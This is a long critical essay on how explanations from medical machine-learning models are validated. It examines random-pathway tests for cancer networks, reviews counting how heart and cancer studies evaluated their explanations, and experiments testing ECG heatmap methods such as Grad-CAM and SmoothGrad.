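Their correction may also remove too much. It gave the gene TP53 a negative score, which they interpret as a sign that its importance came from its many connections. But a gene can be both well connected and important in the disease, and subtracting a background score can't fully separate the two. They defend the corrected ranking partly by its agreement with the literature, but the same kind of evidence made the original rankings look convincing.

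### Would random biology do worse?

Caranzano, Pancotti and colleagues (2025), in *Sparsity is All You Need*, took 15 published networks and replaced their biological connections with random ones, keeping the number of connections the same. They ran each version 20 times. None of the 15 did significantly better with real pathways, and three did significantly better with random ones. The differences were small, as the results for those three and P-NET show (higher is better on every measure):

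| Model | Task | Measure | Real pathways | Random pathways |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PathDNN | Drug sensitivity | R² | 0.801 | 0.806 |
| MPVNN | Survival | Concordance index | 0.632 | 0.645 |
| DeepKEGG | Cancer recurrence | AUC | 0.892 | 0.897 |
| P-NET | Spread of prostate cancer | AUC | 0.899 | 0.887 to 0.896 |

Caranzano and colleagues suggest that these networks benefit from having few connections, which makes them less likely to overfit small datasets, and that the choice of connections hardly matters.

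Of the 100 features that DeepKEGG ranked highest, 21 were known to be related to tumours, compared with 20 in the version with random pathways. Finding familiar cancer genes near the top is therefore no evidence that the pathways helped. This comparison covers only the ranking of input features, which keep their correct names in both versions. The pathway units in the random version have meaningless labels, and a researcher could not tell this from the network's accuracy.

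Li, Hostallero and Emad (2023), in *Interpretable deep learning architectures for improving drug response prediction performance*, found something similar for four drug-response models. When they tested the models on new cell lines, or on new pairings of familiar drugs and cell lines, three performed within 2% of their random versions. The fourth, consDeepSignaling, performed up to 15% better with real pathways but still much worse than the others.

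Real pathways helped most of the models that used drug targets to predict the effects of new drugs. About 70% of the real pathways contained more drug targets than random pathways of the same size, which made it easier to tell drugs apart. The models did use biological knowledge, but this doesn't show that their pathway units track what happens inside the cell.

Li and colleagues also included a predictor that ignored the cell and gave each drug's average response in the training data. On new cell lines, its predictions correlated with the measured responses at 0.871, compared with 0.857 for PathDNN and 0.864 for a version of HiDRA. Gimeno's group had subtracted each drug's average response. Without that correction, a model can score well mostly by learning which drugs are strong, and its explanation then has little to do with the individual tumour.

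Real biological networks do outperform random ones in some experiments. *Graph Structured Neural Networks for Perturbation Biology* (2024) reports an average improvement of 24% with a real network over a random one, although the random version still beat several standard designs. In *NetNorM* (2017), which used a gene network to adjust patients' mutation data, the real network predicted melanoma survival better than all 10 random ones, and lung cancer survival better than eight of 10. However, *Current composite-feature classification methods do not outperform simple single-genes classifiers* (2013), a breast cancer study, reports that shuffling the protein networks did not reduce accuracy. Whether real biology helps seems to depend on the task and the method, so developers need to test each model against a version with a random network.

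A tie in that test means that good accuracy can't be used as evidence for the labels. The labels could still be meaningful, since a network could use real pathways sensibly and be no more accurate.

### Where reviewers stand in 2026

*Explainable AI for multi-omics in precision medicine* (Hasnain, Hameed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 116 studies, chosen from 847 records, of models that combine several kinds of molecular data. Hasnain and colleagues are more cautious than Wysocka and colleagues. They warn that explanations can be unstable and may reflect differences between laboratories, that there is no standard benchmark for biological plausibility, and that few models have had rigorous clinical validation. They want laboratory experiments or independent patient data before anyone treats a highly ranked gene as a biomarker.

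But Hasnain and colleagues also say that Pathformer, DeepKEGG and GraphPath "enable direct pathway-level identification". Caranzano and colleagues tested all three networks the year before, and none was significantly more accurate with real pathways than with random ones. Hasnain and colleagues still count agreement with established biology as a reason to be more confident in a model.

### A mechanism for the biologist or a rule for the doctor

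Hasnain and colleagues argue that a model used to choose a treatment needs a more rigorous and patient-specific explanation than one used for screening. DrugCell's ranking of processes is poorly suited to choosing a treatment. It covers one drug across all cell lines, so two patients with very different tumours would get the same list for that drug. A doctor also couldn't work out the model's recommendation from the list, or check it by hand against 3,008 genes.

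Healthcare IT News reported that DrugCell's recommendations "can be explained to human clinicians". DrugCell's developers hoped to test it in clinical studies, but one of them, Park, cautioned in Technology Networks' *AI Platform Matches Tumor to Most Effective Drug Combo* that their cell lines do not represent the full variety of cancer.

The ranking is more useful to a biologist, who wants ideas about how a drug works and can test them. A wrong idea leads only to a wasted experiment, so a list with a few good candidates among many bad ones may still be worth having.

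By contrast, the short trees that Gimeno's group preferred let a doctor reach a recommendation in a minute and see exactly which answers led to it, but a biologist would learn little from them about how the drug works.

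## How often do studies test their explanations at all?

Most of the experiments that cast doubt on biology-based cancer networks came from researchers who retrained other people's models. Researchers can also test their own explanations before publishing them, and Salih and colleagues counted how many heart researchers had done so.

### The count for 213 heart studies

The 213 studies are all in English and predate the last search, in August 2023. The search covered only titles and abstracts, so it probably missed studies that mention an explanation method only in the main text. Most of the studies (170) classify patients, for instance as having a disease or not. Irregular heart rhythms were the most common subject (41 studies), followed by heart failure (30).

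Salih and colleagues sorted the papers by how the researchers had evaluated their explanations:

| Evaluation | Papers | Share of the 213 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 92 | 43.2% |
| Comparison with earlier publications | 79 | 37.1% |
| Computed measure (proxy) | 27 | 12.7% |
| Clinicians or other experts | 23 | 10.8% |

The rows add up to 221 rather than 213 because some papers appear in more than one row. Salih and colleagues say that eight studies used two kinds of evaluation, which would explain the eight extra entries. But the notes to their tables list only six such studies, one of which used all three kinds, and these explain only seven of the extra entries. The review also gives the share of papers with a computed measure as 11%, although 27 of 213 is 12.7%. These errors are too small to matter much. It is more misleading to call the 92 papers that did not evaluate their explanations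 "most" of the sample, since the other 121 (57%) did so in some way.

In most of those 121 papers, though, the evaluation consisted only of citing earlier work that agreed. Excluding these papers leaves 46 or 47, about 22% of the sample.

Salih and colleagues suggest several reasons for this: earlier publications are easy to find, specialists' time is expensive, and computed measures are still under development. For a rare disease, there may be no experts or literature to consult. The point about computed measures is the least convincing, because a perturbation test needs only the model and the data, which the researchers already have. SHAP and Grad-CAM were also the most common methods in the 92 papers without any evaluation, with 25 and 20 papers, so this group was not mostly about unusual methods.

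### What the computed measures tested

Many of the measures in the 27 papers with a computed measure don't test whether the explanation is faithful to the model.

Some studies test their explanations. Two teams removed the top-ranked features and retrained the model. Wall and colleagues used SHAP to explain a model that estimates the heart's age from an ECG, then shuffled each feature among the patients. The features that SHAP had ranked highly had a large effect on the model's output. Going by the short descriptions that Salih and colleagues give, about seven of the 27 papers used a test of this sort, including one that measured how closely LIME's simple formula matched the black box and one that ran a sanity check. In another of the seven, Prifti and colleagues hid parts of the ECG both to explain the model and to test the explanation, but they did not compare the two results.

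Other teams compared one model with another. Karri and colleagues predicted which patients would develop atrial fibrillation after an operation, and checked SHAP's ranking of the variables against the coefficients of a logistic regression. The two partly matched. This result is hard to interpret because two models can reach similar accuracy with different variables, so neither a match nor a mismatch would show whether SHAP's explanation of its own model was correct.

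Ganeshkumar and colleagues measured how well Grad-CAM's heatmaps for eight heart diseases correlated with the changes each disease causes in the ECG. Salih and colleagues conclude from this that the model based its decisions on the right features. But the correlation shows only that the heatmaps were plausible, meaning that they marked the expected parts of the ECG. The P-wave heatmap from the earlier example would pass the same test.

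A few of the measures seem unrelated to explanations. Karoui and colleagues measured their model's accuracy by calculating the difference between the true and estimated times at which the electrical signal reaches parts of the heart, and Mokhtari and colleagues measured theirs by calculating how far the model's estimated frames in an ultrasound video were from the true ones.

### Who the experts were

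Of the 23 papers with an expert evaluation, 11 had explanations that fully matched what the experts expected, and 12 had explanations that partly matched. Salih and colleagues record no case in which experts rejected the explanations.

They criticise these papers for saying little about the experts, and write that the majority did not specify how many took part. Their own table gives a number for 12 of the 23, so just under half did not. Those 12 papers used 38 experts in total, with a median of two. Four relied on a single expert, and one used 13. Only three papers gave the experts' years of experience. One used a cardiologist with 40 years, another used two cardiologists with more than 10 years each, and the third used the group of 13, who averaged 16 years.

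A study with one expert can't show whether a second expert would have agreed. This is a serious gap because, as Salih and colleagues warn, an explanation can satisfy one user and be incomprehensible to another.

The experts' tasks also differed between studies. Pičulin and colleagues had 13 experts assess SHAP explanations from a model that predicts the condition of patients with hypertrophic cardiomyopathy (an abnormally thick heart muscle) 10 years ahead. Pérez-Pelegrí and colleagues had two cardiologists outline the left ventricle by hand, and compared the outlines with a heatmap from a model that estimates the ventricle's volume. Kukar and colleagues asked four physicians to score regions of the heart muscle on scans for signs of coronary artery disease. The scores were close to the values the model extracted from the scans. This comparison seems to test the measurements used in the model's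 if-then rules more than the rules themselves.

### The study that the reviewers recommend

Salih and colleagues were reluctant to say which study had the best explanations, because cardiologists differ in what they understand. But they singled out one study, by Zhang and colleagues, as "robust and reasonable". That study used photoplethysmography, which records the pulse by shining light through the skin.

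Zhang and colleagues applied three attribution methods to the recordings: DeepSHAP (a version of SHAP for neural networks) and two gradient-based methods, guided saliency and integrated gradients. Experts also marked the recordings. To measure how well each method's marks agreed with the experts', the researchers used a score they called congruence. They also treated the marking as a classification task and calculated the accuracy and specificity of each method's marks. They then checked whether these scores rose and fell with the model's performance.

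This testing is better than that in most of the other 212 studies. Using three methods lets readers see where they disagree, and a numerical comparison is harder to skew than a cardiologist's general approval. The final check is also useful because a score that stayed high even when the model performed badly would be a poor guide to whether to trust the model.

Salih and colleagues count the study as both an expert evaluation and a computed one, and praise it for combining the two. Both evaluations depend on the same experts' marks, so neither tests faithfulness. By their account, the study did not alter the marked parts of the recording to see whether the model's output changed. Their table also doesn't list how many experts took part.

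### Why almost every explanation passed

Salih and colleagues also recorded whether each evaluation agreed with the explanation. Of the 129 evaluations in the 121 papers, they found only one that contradicted the explanation. Prifti and colleagues made no comparison, and all the other evaluations agreed at least in part.

That result is suspiciously good, given that all 16 heatmap methods that Jin and colleagues tested fell short on truthfulness. Either explanations work far better on heart data than on brain and knee data, or most of these evaluations were too easy to pass.

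Comparison with the literature is a particularly easy test for an explanation to pass. Salih and colleagues point out that many factors contribute to a complex condition such as heart failure. Two explanation methods can therefore give different lists of predictors for the same disease and both match earlier findings. Both lists would pass the test, but if they are supposed to describe the same model, they can't both be right about which predictors it relies on most.

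Some arithmetic shows how weak the test can be. Suppose a hospital's records contain 50 variables, and earlier studies have linked 30 of them to heart failure. An explanation method that picked its top five at random would include exactly $k$ known predictors with probability

$$P(k) = \frac{\binom{30}{k}\binom{20}{5-k}}{\binom{50}{5}}$$

If earlier studies had linked 30 of the 50 variables to the disease, a random list of five would include at least one known predictor 99% of the time and at least three 69% of the time. With three or more, the researchers could truthfully write that most of their top predictors agreed with the literature. If earlier studies had linked only five of the 50 variables to the disease, a random list would include three or more of them about once in 200 attempts, so agreement would be much better evidence. Real hospital records are probably closer to the first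 case, because hospitals tend to record things that doctors already think are important.

Even an explanation that matches the literature perfectly may not describe the model accurately, because the literature is about the disease. High blood pressure, for example, raises the risk of heart failure whether or not a particular model uses it.

Gandin and colleagues trained a deep learning model to predict heart failure in people with diabetes. The features identified as important included high blood pressure, duration of diabetes, a score for other illnesses, and the use of diuretics, drugs that remove excess fluid. The researchers acknowledged that all of these were already well known. But doctors also prescribe diuretics for the fluid retention that heart failure causes, so the model might partly have been detecting patients whose doctors already suspected the disease. Someone checking the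 features against the literature would count that as a success.

The only contradiction came from Aufiero and colleagues, who studied congenital long QT syndrome, an inherited condition in which the heart takes too long to recover electrically after each beat. The usual sign on an ECG is a long gap between the start of the QRS complex and the end of the T wave, but Grad-CAM indicated that their model relied mostly on the QRS complex. Salih and colleagues describe this as a novel finding.

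It may be one, but the model could also have used the QRS complex as a landmark for measuring the gap, or picked up a difference in how the recordings were made, or Grad-CAM could have marked the wrong place. Researchers could start to separate these possibilities by altering the QRS complex to see whether the prediction changed, and by repeating the work with recordings from other hospitals. Salih and colleagues list only a comparison with the literature for this study, and no expert or computed evaluation.

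The 78 explanations that agreed with earlier work counted as confirmed, and the one that disagreed was considered a discovery, so no result could have counted against an explanation. The developers of DeepMOCCA, the cancer survival model, had treated their ranked genes the same way.

Some of the near-perfect agreement between explanations and the literature could come from checks that worked. Comparing an explanation with the literature can catch gross faults, such as a model that relies on a patient's record number. A team that found such a fault would presumably fix the model before publishing, so the failure would never appear in a review. Published papers can't show how much of the agreement arose this way. Researchers could make the comparison more informative by writing down beforehand which predictors would count as wrong. They could also train the same model on shuffled outcomes,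 as Esser-Skala and Fortelny did for prostate cancer, and see whether its list of predictors matches the literature just as well.

### Counts from other reviews

Haupt, Maurer and Thomas (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Radiological Cardiovascular Imaging*, reviewed 28 studies of heart and blood vessel scans published between January 2015 and March 2025. Grad-CAM appeared in 15 of them and SHAP in nine. They conclude that evaluation was largely qualitative and that only a minority of teams consulted experts or compared heatmaps with a known answer, but they don't count either group. Citing "a recent review", they also report that 43% of heart studies had not formally assessed their explanations. Haupt and colleagues list a review by Salih and colleagues that has the same figure, so the 43% in both articles almost certainly comes from a single count.

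Haupt and colleagues are also generous in finding it reassuring that heatmaps often fall on the anatomy known to be involved in a disease. They give the example of an ultrasound model for hypertrophic cardiomyopathy that focused on the wall between the ventricles, although none of the nine ultrasound studies in their tables is about that condition. Elsewhere they concede that a heatmap may cover a whole ventricle and leave the doctor to guess what the model detected there. A map that large will nearly always include the right anatomy, so the overlap shows little.

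In one of the 28 studies that Haupt and colleagues reviewed, Matsumoto and colleagues trained a model to detect atrial fibrillation from chest X-rays, on which the condition is not directly visible. Haupt and colleagues say that the heatmaps support the model's "clinical plausibility". That plausibility means little, because doctors don't know what atrial fibrillation should look like on an X-ray, and almost any heatmap over the heart would have seemed plausible.

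For cancer, the largest count comes from Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging*, who reviewed 371 studies published between 2017 and 2024. They found some validation of the explanations in 193 studies (52%) and none in 178 (48%). That looks close to the result for heart studies, but the kinds of evaluation were very different:

| Kind of evaluation | Heart studies | Cancer imaging studies |
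| --- | --- | --- |
| Experts or users | 11% | 28% |
| Computed or quantitative measure | 13% | 3% |
| Earlier publications or clinical knowledge | 37% | 2% |
| A mixture, as a separate category | Not used | 20% |
| None | 43% | 48% |

Some of the difference is probably real. A radiologist can comment on a heatmap on a scan straight away, whereas many heart models use health records and produce a list of predictors that is easy to compare with published lists. But the reviewers also defined validation differently. For Fotopoulos and colleagues, validation against clinical knowledge meant, for example, comparing the explanation with tissue samples or with radiologists' standards, and they found only eight studies that did this. If they had also counted every paper that cited earlier findings to support its explanation, as Salih and colleagues did, many of the 178 studies without validation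 would probably have counted as validated.

Some of their other categories are loose too. They included expert feedback even if the researchers hadn't called it validation, and they drew up the categories while reading the studies instead of fixing them in advance. They say the quantitative measures, such as the AUC, mostly assessed the model's predictions and not its explanations. By that standard, even the 3% in the table is too high. The mixed category has the same fault. It includes a study that used SHAP alongside a review by radiologists, but SHAP produced the explanation, so only the radiologists evaluated it.

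Fotopoulos and colleagues also report that validation was much more common for mammography (76.9%) and ultrasound (72.2%) than for CT (44.8%) and MRI (43.1%). None of these percentages is possible with the numbers of studies they give. For example, 72.2% of 63 ultrasound studies would be 45.5 studies. They extended their search by a year after peer review, so the percentages may come from the earlier, smaller sample. The gap between types of scan could still be real, but its size is uncertain.

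The review *Application of explainable artificial intelligence integrating with electronic health record in oncology* describes the same weakness in cancer models that use health records instead of scans, where assessments often stop at visualization or at whether an explanation seems plausible.

### The 87% figure for cancer

The rate was much worse in a 2025 systematic review by Mohamed and colleagues of 69 studies on cancer diagnosis, prognosis and treatment planning. *A generative AI multi-agent framework with integrated XAI governance for cancer diagnostics* (Barki, Chouchen and colleagues, 2026) reports the review's finding that 87% of the studies, or about 60, lacked a rigorous assessment of their explanations.

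Barki and colleagues do not say what Mohamed's group counted as rigorous, and the figure means little without that. Fotopoulos and colleagues would count a study as validated if one radiologist approved some heatmaps, but that study might well fail a test of rigour. Barki and colleagues also use the figure to argue for their own system, which would score explanations before clinicians see them, so they have a reason to stress the problem.

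They also report that 83% of the studies in the same review excluded clinicians and that 73% excluded them from the design of the system. These figures are inconsistent if 83% means no involvement at all, because every study without clinicians would also lack them in its design, making the second figure at least 83%. The wording in their abstract, that clinicians were excluded from "development or evaluation", fits the figures better. On that reading, 83% of the studies left clinicians out of at least one stage, and some of those studies may still have asked clinicians to judge the explanations.

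Abbas, Jeong and Lee (2025) reported the most extreme result. According to Barki and colleagues, they analysed 62 studies of clinical decision support systems and found none that had evaluated the fidelity of explanations, clinicians' trust or usability in real-world settings. Unlike trust and usability, fidelity can be tested outside a clinic. If Abbas and colleagues required a real-world setting for all three, their result is less surprising and gives little indication of how many teams had tested fidelity in the laboratory.

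### How the definition changes the percentage

The heart studies can be counted again under stricter definitions, using the tables that Salih and colleagues provide:

| What counts as testing an explanation | Heart studies that did it | Heart studies that did not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any evaluation, including agreement with earlier publications | 121 | 43% |
| Experts or a computed measure | 46 or 47 | 78% |
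| A test of whether the explanation reflects the model | About 7 | 97% |

The last row is approximate because it relies on one-line descriptions of each test, and a more generous reader might add two or three papers. The same 213 papers can still support a claim that 43% of studies leave their explanations untested or that nearly all do. The 78% in the middle row is not far from the 87% reported for cancer, so heart and cancer researchers may be about equally careful, despite the large gap between the published figures.

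The review *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* shows the same effect within a single article. It lists expert or clinician review as the evaluation approach in 12 studies (19.7%), but reports that at least one clinician reviewed the explanations in 28 (45.9%). It also identifies eight studies with a quantitative evaluation, but counts none of them as a formal test of faithfulness.

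The percentages also depend on which studies the reviewers start with. Salih and colleagues and Fotopoulos and colleagues included only studies that offered an explanation, and many studies do not. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* found explanations in only 18.8% of studies, and Barki and colleagues cite a count of three in 21 for pancreatic cancer. If about half of the brain tumour studies with explanations had validated them, as in cancer imaging generally, then roughly one in 10 of all brain tumour studies would have checked an explanation, even by the loosest standard.

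Other researchers could run the missing tests later if the original teams shared enough of their work, but Fotopoulos and colleagues found that only 65 of the 371 cancer imaging studies shared any code. The proportion rose from 15.8% for studies published up to 2023 to 19% for those published in 2024. For most of the studies that shared no code, only the original team can check whether the published heatmaps were faithful.

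## Do heatmaps on ECGs show what the model relied on?

Reviewers usually can't test a published heatmap because they have neither the model nor the data. In a study published in March 2026, Arends and colleagues trained their own ECG networks and tested 12 attribution methods on them. Most of the methods did poorly on at least one test. Grad-CAM belongs to the family of methods that Ayano's group had found most often in ECG studies, and it did worst on the test that came closest to measuring faithfulness.

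### Ninety networks and 12 methods

The team used 873,710 ECGs that the hospital recorded from 192,257 patients between 1997 and 2020. Each network received a *median beat*, a single representative heartbeat that the recording software computes from the full ten-second tracing. The team left out the four leads that can be calculated from the others, so a network could not use them to calculate a deleted wave.

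The nine diagnoses were normal (sinus) rhythm, atrial fibrillation, slow and fast sinus rhythm, first-degree atrioventricular block, right and left bundle branch block, low QRS voltage, and left ventricular hypertrophy, a thickening of the heart's main pumping chamber. For each diagnosis, the team trained the same network ten times from different random starting weights, for a total of 90 networks. The average AUROC (also called AUC), on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, was above 0.95 for every diagnosis.

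The design has some limits. A median beat leaves out the gaps between beats, which most cardiologists would look at first, so the networks for atrial fibrillation and for fast and slow rhythms had to rely on the shape of one beat. The labels came from the recording software unless a physician had corrected them, so the networks were partly learning to copy that software. The team tested the maps on only 1,351 ECGs from 250 patients, because making a map takes far more computing than making a prediction.

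The 12 methods fall roughly into four groups:

| What the score measures | Methods |
| --- | --- |
| How much the output would respond to a slight change in each voltage | Saliency, SmoothGrad |
| That response multiplied by the voltage itself | Gradient × Input |
| How much each voltage contributes compared with a reference signal | Integrated Gradients, the same with SmoothGrad, DeepLift, DeepLiftSHAP, GradientSHAP, Shapley sampling |
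| Which learned patterns were active, or a filtered version of the gradient | Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM |

SmoothGrad averages the saliency maps of many slightly noisy copies of the same ECG. Guided Grad-CAM combines Grad-CAM with guided backpropagation.

### Twelve methods on the same ECG

In the first experiment, the team made maps of the same ECG and the same network with every method, then calculated the correlation between each pair of maps:

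$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(b_i-\bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (b_i-\bar b)^2}}$$

Here $a_i$ and $b_i$ are two methods' scores for the same voltage, and $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ are the average scores in each map. A value of 1 means the maps have the same pattern, and 0 means they are unrelated.

Methods that compare the ECG with a reference signal mostly agreed with each other. The correlation between GradientSHAP and the smoothed version of Integrated Gradients was 0.96, although DeepLiftSHAP agreed less closely, with a correlation of 0.34. Within the Grad-CAM group, the correlations were below 0.10, apart from 0.37 between Guided Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation, which is part of Guided Grad-CAM. Gradient × Input correlated moderately with the methods that use a reference signal, but the other correlations between groups were low.

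This doesn't show that any of the methods is wrong. Suppose a network's score is 4 times the height of the P wave plus the height of the R wave (the tall spike in the QRS complex). In one patient, the P wave is 0.1 mV high and the R wave is 1.0 mV high.

| Method | P wave | R wave |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Saliency | 4 | 1 |
| Gradient × Input | 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 | 1 × 1.0 = 1.0 |

Saliency ranks the P wave first because a small change there would change the score most. Gradient × Input ranks the R wave first because it contributes most of this patient's score. Both rankings are correct because the methods measure different things. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) argues more generally that disagreement between methods comes mostly from what they measure, including the reference value each one assumes, and much less from differences in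 quality. Arends and colleagues accept this and treat the first experiment as a description of the methods, not a test of them.

Different heatmap methods can highlight different parts of the same ECG, which matters to a reader who sees only one map. *Unlocking the black box* (2026), a conference abstract about a network that detects heart attacks in emergency patients, applied Grad-CAM, saliency and a variant of SmoothGrad to the same ECG. Each method marked different regions, but all the regions were clinically relevant, so a cardiologist shown any one of the maps would probably have approved it.

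Agreement between methods is also weaker evidence when the methods are related. In *ExECG*, Jang and Jo (2026) applied six methods to one lead of an ECG. Four of them (saliency, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM) marked the P wave, which Jang and Jo took as a sign that their atrial fibrillation model relies on it. But SmoothGrad averages saliency maps and Guided Grad-CAM contains Grad-CAM, so the four results are closer to two independent results than to four. The other two methods marked something else.

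### Retraining the network

The second experiment kept the method fixed and compared its maps across the ten networks trained for the same diagnosis. For most methods the average correlation was between 0.41 and 0.65. Guided Grad-CAM had the lowest, 0.29, and SmoothGrad the highest, 0.82. Grad-CAM varied most, with a standard deviation of 0.39. (The article gives the overall average as 0.52 and the lowest average for any diagnosis as 0.54, which can't both be right, but the error is too small to matter.) Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one map that the other accounts for, so 0.29 corresponds to about 8% and 0.82 to about 67%.

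Arends and colleagues count low correlations between maps against the methods, since equally good networks "should" get similar explanations. This assumes that the networks work in similar ways, which may be false. Left bundle branch block produces a deep S wave in leads V1 and V2 and a broad R wave in V5 and V6. One network could learn to use the S wave and another the R wave. Both would be accurate, but their maps would hardly correlate even if perfectly faithful, because the team compared the maps point by point in every lead.

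Studies outside cardiology have found evidence of this. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (2021) reports that credit-risk models with similar accuracy shared fewer than two of their five most important features, and interprets this as a sign that the models reach their predictions by different processes. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, found across 24 datasets that models with identical predictions could have very different attributions, but models of the same type mostly had similar ones. The Utrecht networks all had the same design, so a difference in type can't explain the differences between them.

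To help separate the two explanations, the team could have altered the parts of the ECG marked for network A and measured how much the performance of both A and B dropped. A larger drop for A would mean that the maps reflected real differences between the networks, while equal drops would mean that the differences between the maps were probably noise. The article reports no such comparison.

Until someone does this, the retraining result counts most against using heatmaps to find out where a disease shows up on an ECG. A finding that depends on the starting weights isn't about the disease, as with the cancer networks that Esser-Skala and Fortelny retrained. Instability under retraining matters much less to a hospital that wants to know how its one installed network works.

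### Randomizing the weights

In the third experiment, the team replaced the learned weights of one trained atrial fibrillation network with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output back to the input, and made new maps after each step. A good map should change, as in the simpler check that Lago and colleagues describe.

The correlation with the original map fell within the first three steps for every method, about as fast as the network's accuracy. For most methods, it then dropped to nearly zero. For saliency, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation, it fell more slowly and stayed slightly above that level, even when every layer was random.

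The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) says that with photographs, SmoothGrad still works as a noisy edge detector on a randomized network. The sharpest edges on an ECG are the sides of the QRS complex, so a SmoothGrad map might mark the QRS complex partly because of its shape, regardless of what the network had learned. That would also inflate SmoothGrad's score in the retraining experiment, since all ten maps of an ECG would share the same edges. The 0.82 is therefore less impressive than it looks, though it's hard to say by how much.

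Passing this test doesn't prove much either. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a reporting checklist, calls such checks necessary but not sufficient. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) shows that noisy methods have an advantage, since a map of random noise passes easily because it never resembles another map. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result also depends on the task and the data. Both plain and guided backpropagation passed once the researchers had designed tasks to control for this. The Utrecht result comes from one network for one diagnosis, so it could well differ for the other eight.

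### Altering the marked parts

The last experiment was a perturbation test. For each method, the team replaced the 1% of data points with the highest scores, ran the network again, and repeated this until they had altered 30% of the ECG. They filled in each point from its neighbours and used random noise to stop the network from recognising the filled-in stretches.

| Method | AUROC after altering 30% of the ECG |
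| --- | --- |
| SmoothGrad | About 0.50 |
| Saliency, Gradient × Input, DeepLiftSHAP | About 0.65 |
| Most other methods | About 0.75 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.92 |

The networks did no better than chance after the team altered the points that SmoothGrad had marked, but they still worked well after the team altered the points that Grad-CAM had marked.

SmoothGrad came first in two of the experiments but was one of three methods that did not fully pass a third. Both results are possible because a map can highlight points the network's output depends on and still contain a pattern that would appear whatever the network's weights.

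The size of SmoothGrad's lead is doubtful, however. At 500 samples a second, neighbouring points are 2 milliseconds apart and have almost the same voltage. If a method marks scattered points, filling them in from their neighbours removes very little information, so most of the damage must come from the added noise. Saliency and SmoothGrad mark the points where a small disturbance changes the output most, so a test that adds small disturbances suits them. The networks may also have failed because the signal was unfamiliar, since real ECGs don't have random jumps at chosen points. It isn't clear how large the disturbance was, because the article gives the noise a standard deviation of 0.25 without a unit, and a figure caption describes the filled-in values as "multiplied with Gaussian noise".

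Grad-CAM's result is harder to explain away. Its maps are smooth, so its top 30% should consist of a few long stretches, and replacing a long stretch with a straight line deletes a wave. In a network that filters all the leads together, Grad-CAM also normally gives one score per moment, so the deletion would affect every lead at once. The networks' performance held up anyway. Either they had relied on something else, or they could make the diagnosis from what was left. The second explanation is possible for bundle branch block, which changes the T wave as well as the QRS complex.

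Jin and colleagues compared each method with removal in random order. Arends and colleagues describe no such control, so it isn't clear, for example, whether 0.92 is better or worse than what marking the ECG at random would give.

### Where Grad-CAM does work

Suh, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods for Electrocardiogram*, had reached the opposite conclusion about Grad-CAM. They trained a network to recognise premature beats in eight-second, single-lead strips, using a dataset in which every beat has its own label. They tested 11 attribution methods in three ways: how far the marked area overlapped with the premature beats, whether the highest score fell on one of those beats, and how the prediction changed when they flattened the marked parts first or last. Grad-CAM did best on all three tests. Its overlap score was 0.48, compared with 0.31 for the next-best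 method and 0.11 for random marks.

The two results are probably compatible, because Grad-CAM's heatmaps are coarse. If Suh and colleagues' network shrinks its input as much as the standard 18-layer version does, it reduces 2,049 data points to about 64 positions in the last filtering layer, or eight per second. That is fine enough to pick one beat out of ten, but too coarse to tell a P wave, which lasts about a tenth of a second, from the start of the QRS complex. Arends and colleagues gave their networks only one beat, so being able to pick out the right beat was no help.

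*Clinically Informed Colour Encoding Improves the Localisation and Stability of Explanations* (Hutchinson, Nkgari and Alahmadi, 2026) supports this. It tested eight explanation methods on ECG images of single heartbeats. Grad-CAM's median faithfulness was 0.003 on a perturbation test, and its stability was 0.999. The standard version of the study's network reduces each image to a seven-by-seven grid, so the heatmap hardly changes when the input does and shows very little about which part of the trace mattered.

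Tahsin, Adarbah and Noore (2026), in *X-Beat*, show how easily a Grad-CAM map can pass inspection. Their network sorts pictures of ECGs into four classes with 92% accuracy. From sample heatmaps, they concluded that the network focuses on the waveform, not the margins. Grad-CAM also passed their randomization check, which compared the maps with those of an untrained network. The correlation was −0.04, and the brightest fifths of the two maps had an overlap of 0.14, compared with about 0.11 for two random fifths.

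They then covered parts of the pictures. Covering the centre, where most of the waveform is, lowered the network's confidence by 0.599, and covering the border lowered it by 0.559. They concluded that the network relied "somewhat more" on the centre, but conceded that the small gap suggests a role for the wider image. It could also mean that any large patch lowers the network's confidence, wherever it is placed. The heatmaps had not indicated either possibility.

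For reviews, this particularly undermines evidence that comes from looking at heatmaps. In the studies that Ayano and colleagues reviewed, Grad-CAM and related methods were the most popular, and researchers most often evaluated an explanation by looking at it. Looking may be enough to support a claim that a model picked out the abnormal beat, but most cardiologists would want to know more than that. Salih and colleagues called it a novel finding that a model for long QT syndrome relied on the QRS complex, but the only evidence was a Grad-CAM map, and Grad-CAM is poor at showing whether the QRS complex or the T wave mattered.

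Papers still treat heatmaps as evidence of what a model relied on. *Foundation models for electrocardiogram interpretation* uses Grad-CAM and LIME "to identify which ECG segments drive each prediction", assuming that these methods can do so. *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs*, a review from September 2026, repeats a finding that saliency maps for hypertrophic cardiomyopathy concentrate on the ST segment and T wave. The model may rely on those parts of the ECG, but a reviewer would need a perturbation test to know.

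### One hospital and one kind of network

Bhardwaj, Vasudev and Jayaraman (2026), in *From signal to bedside*, a letter in the same journal, accept the conclusions of Arends and colleagues but list weaknesses in the method. All the data came from one centre. All the networks had the same architecture. The team chose the methods' settings by adjusting them until further changes made no visible difference to the maps, and nobody repeated the analysis on outside data. So some of the instability could belong to this dataset or this kind of network. (Their larger complaint, that the study did not measure any effect on clinical decisions, is about a different layer of evidence.)

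The first two objections would be stronger if the study had recommended a method. A researcher using SmoothGrad on a different network in a different hospital can't rely on the Utrecht ranking. But the main conclusion is that nobody should assume the methods work, and showing that they are unreliable in one large, ordinary setting is enough to support it. Arends and colleagues also found that the methods behaved similarly for diagnoses their networks handled well and those they handled less well.

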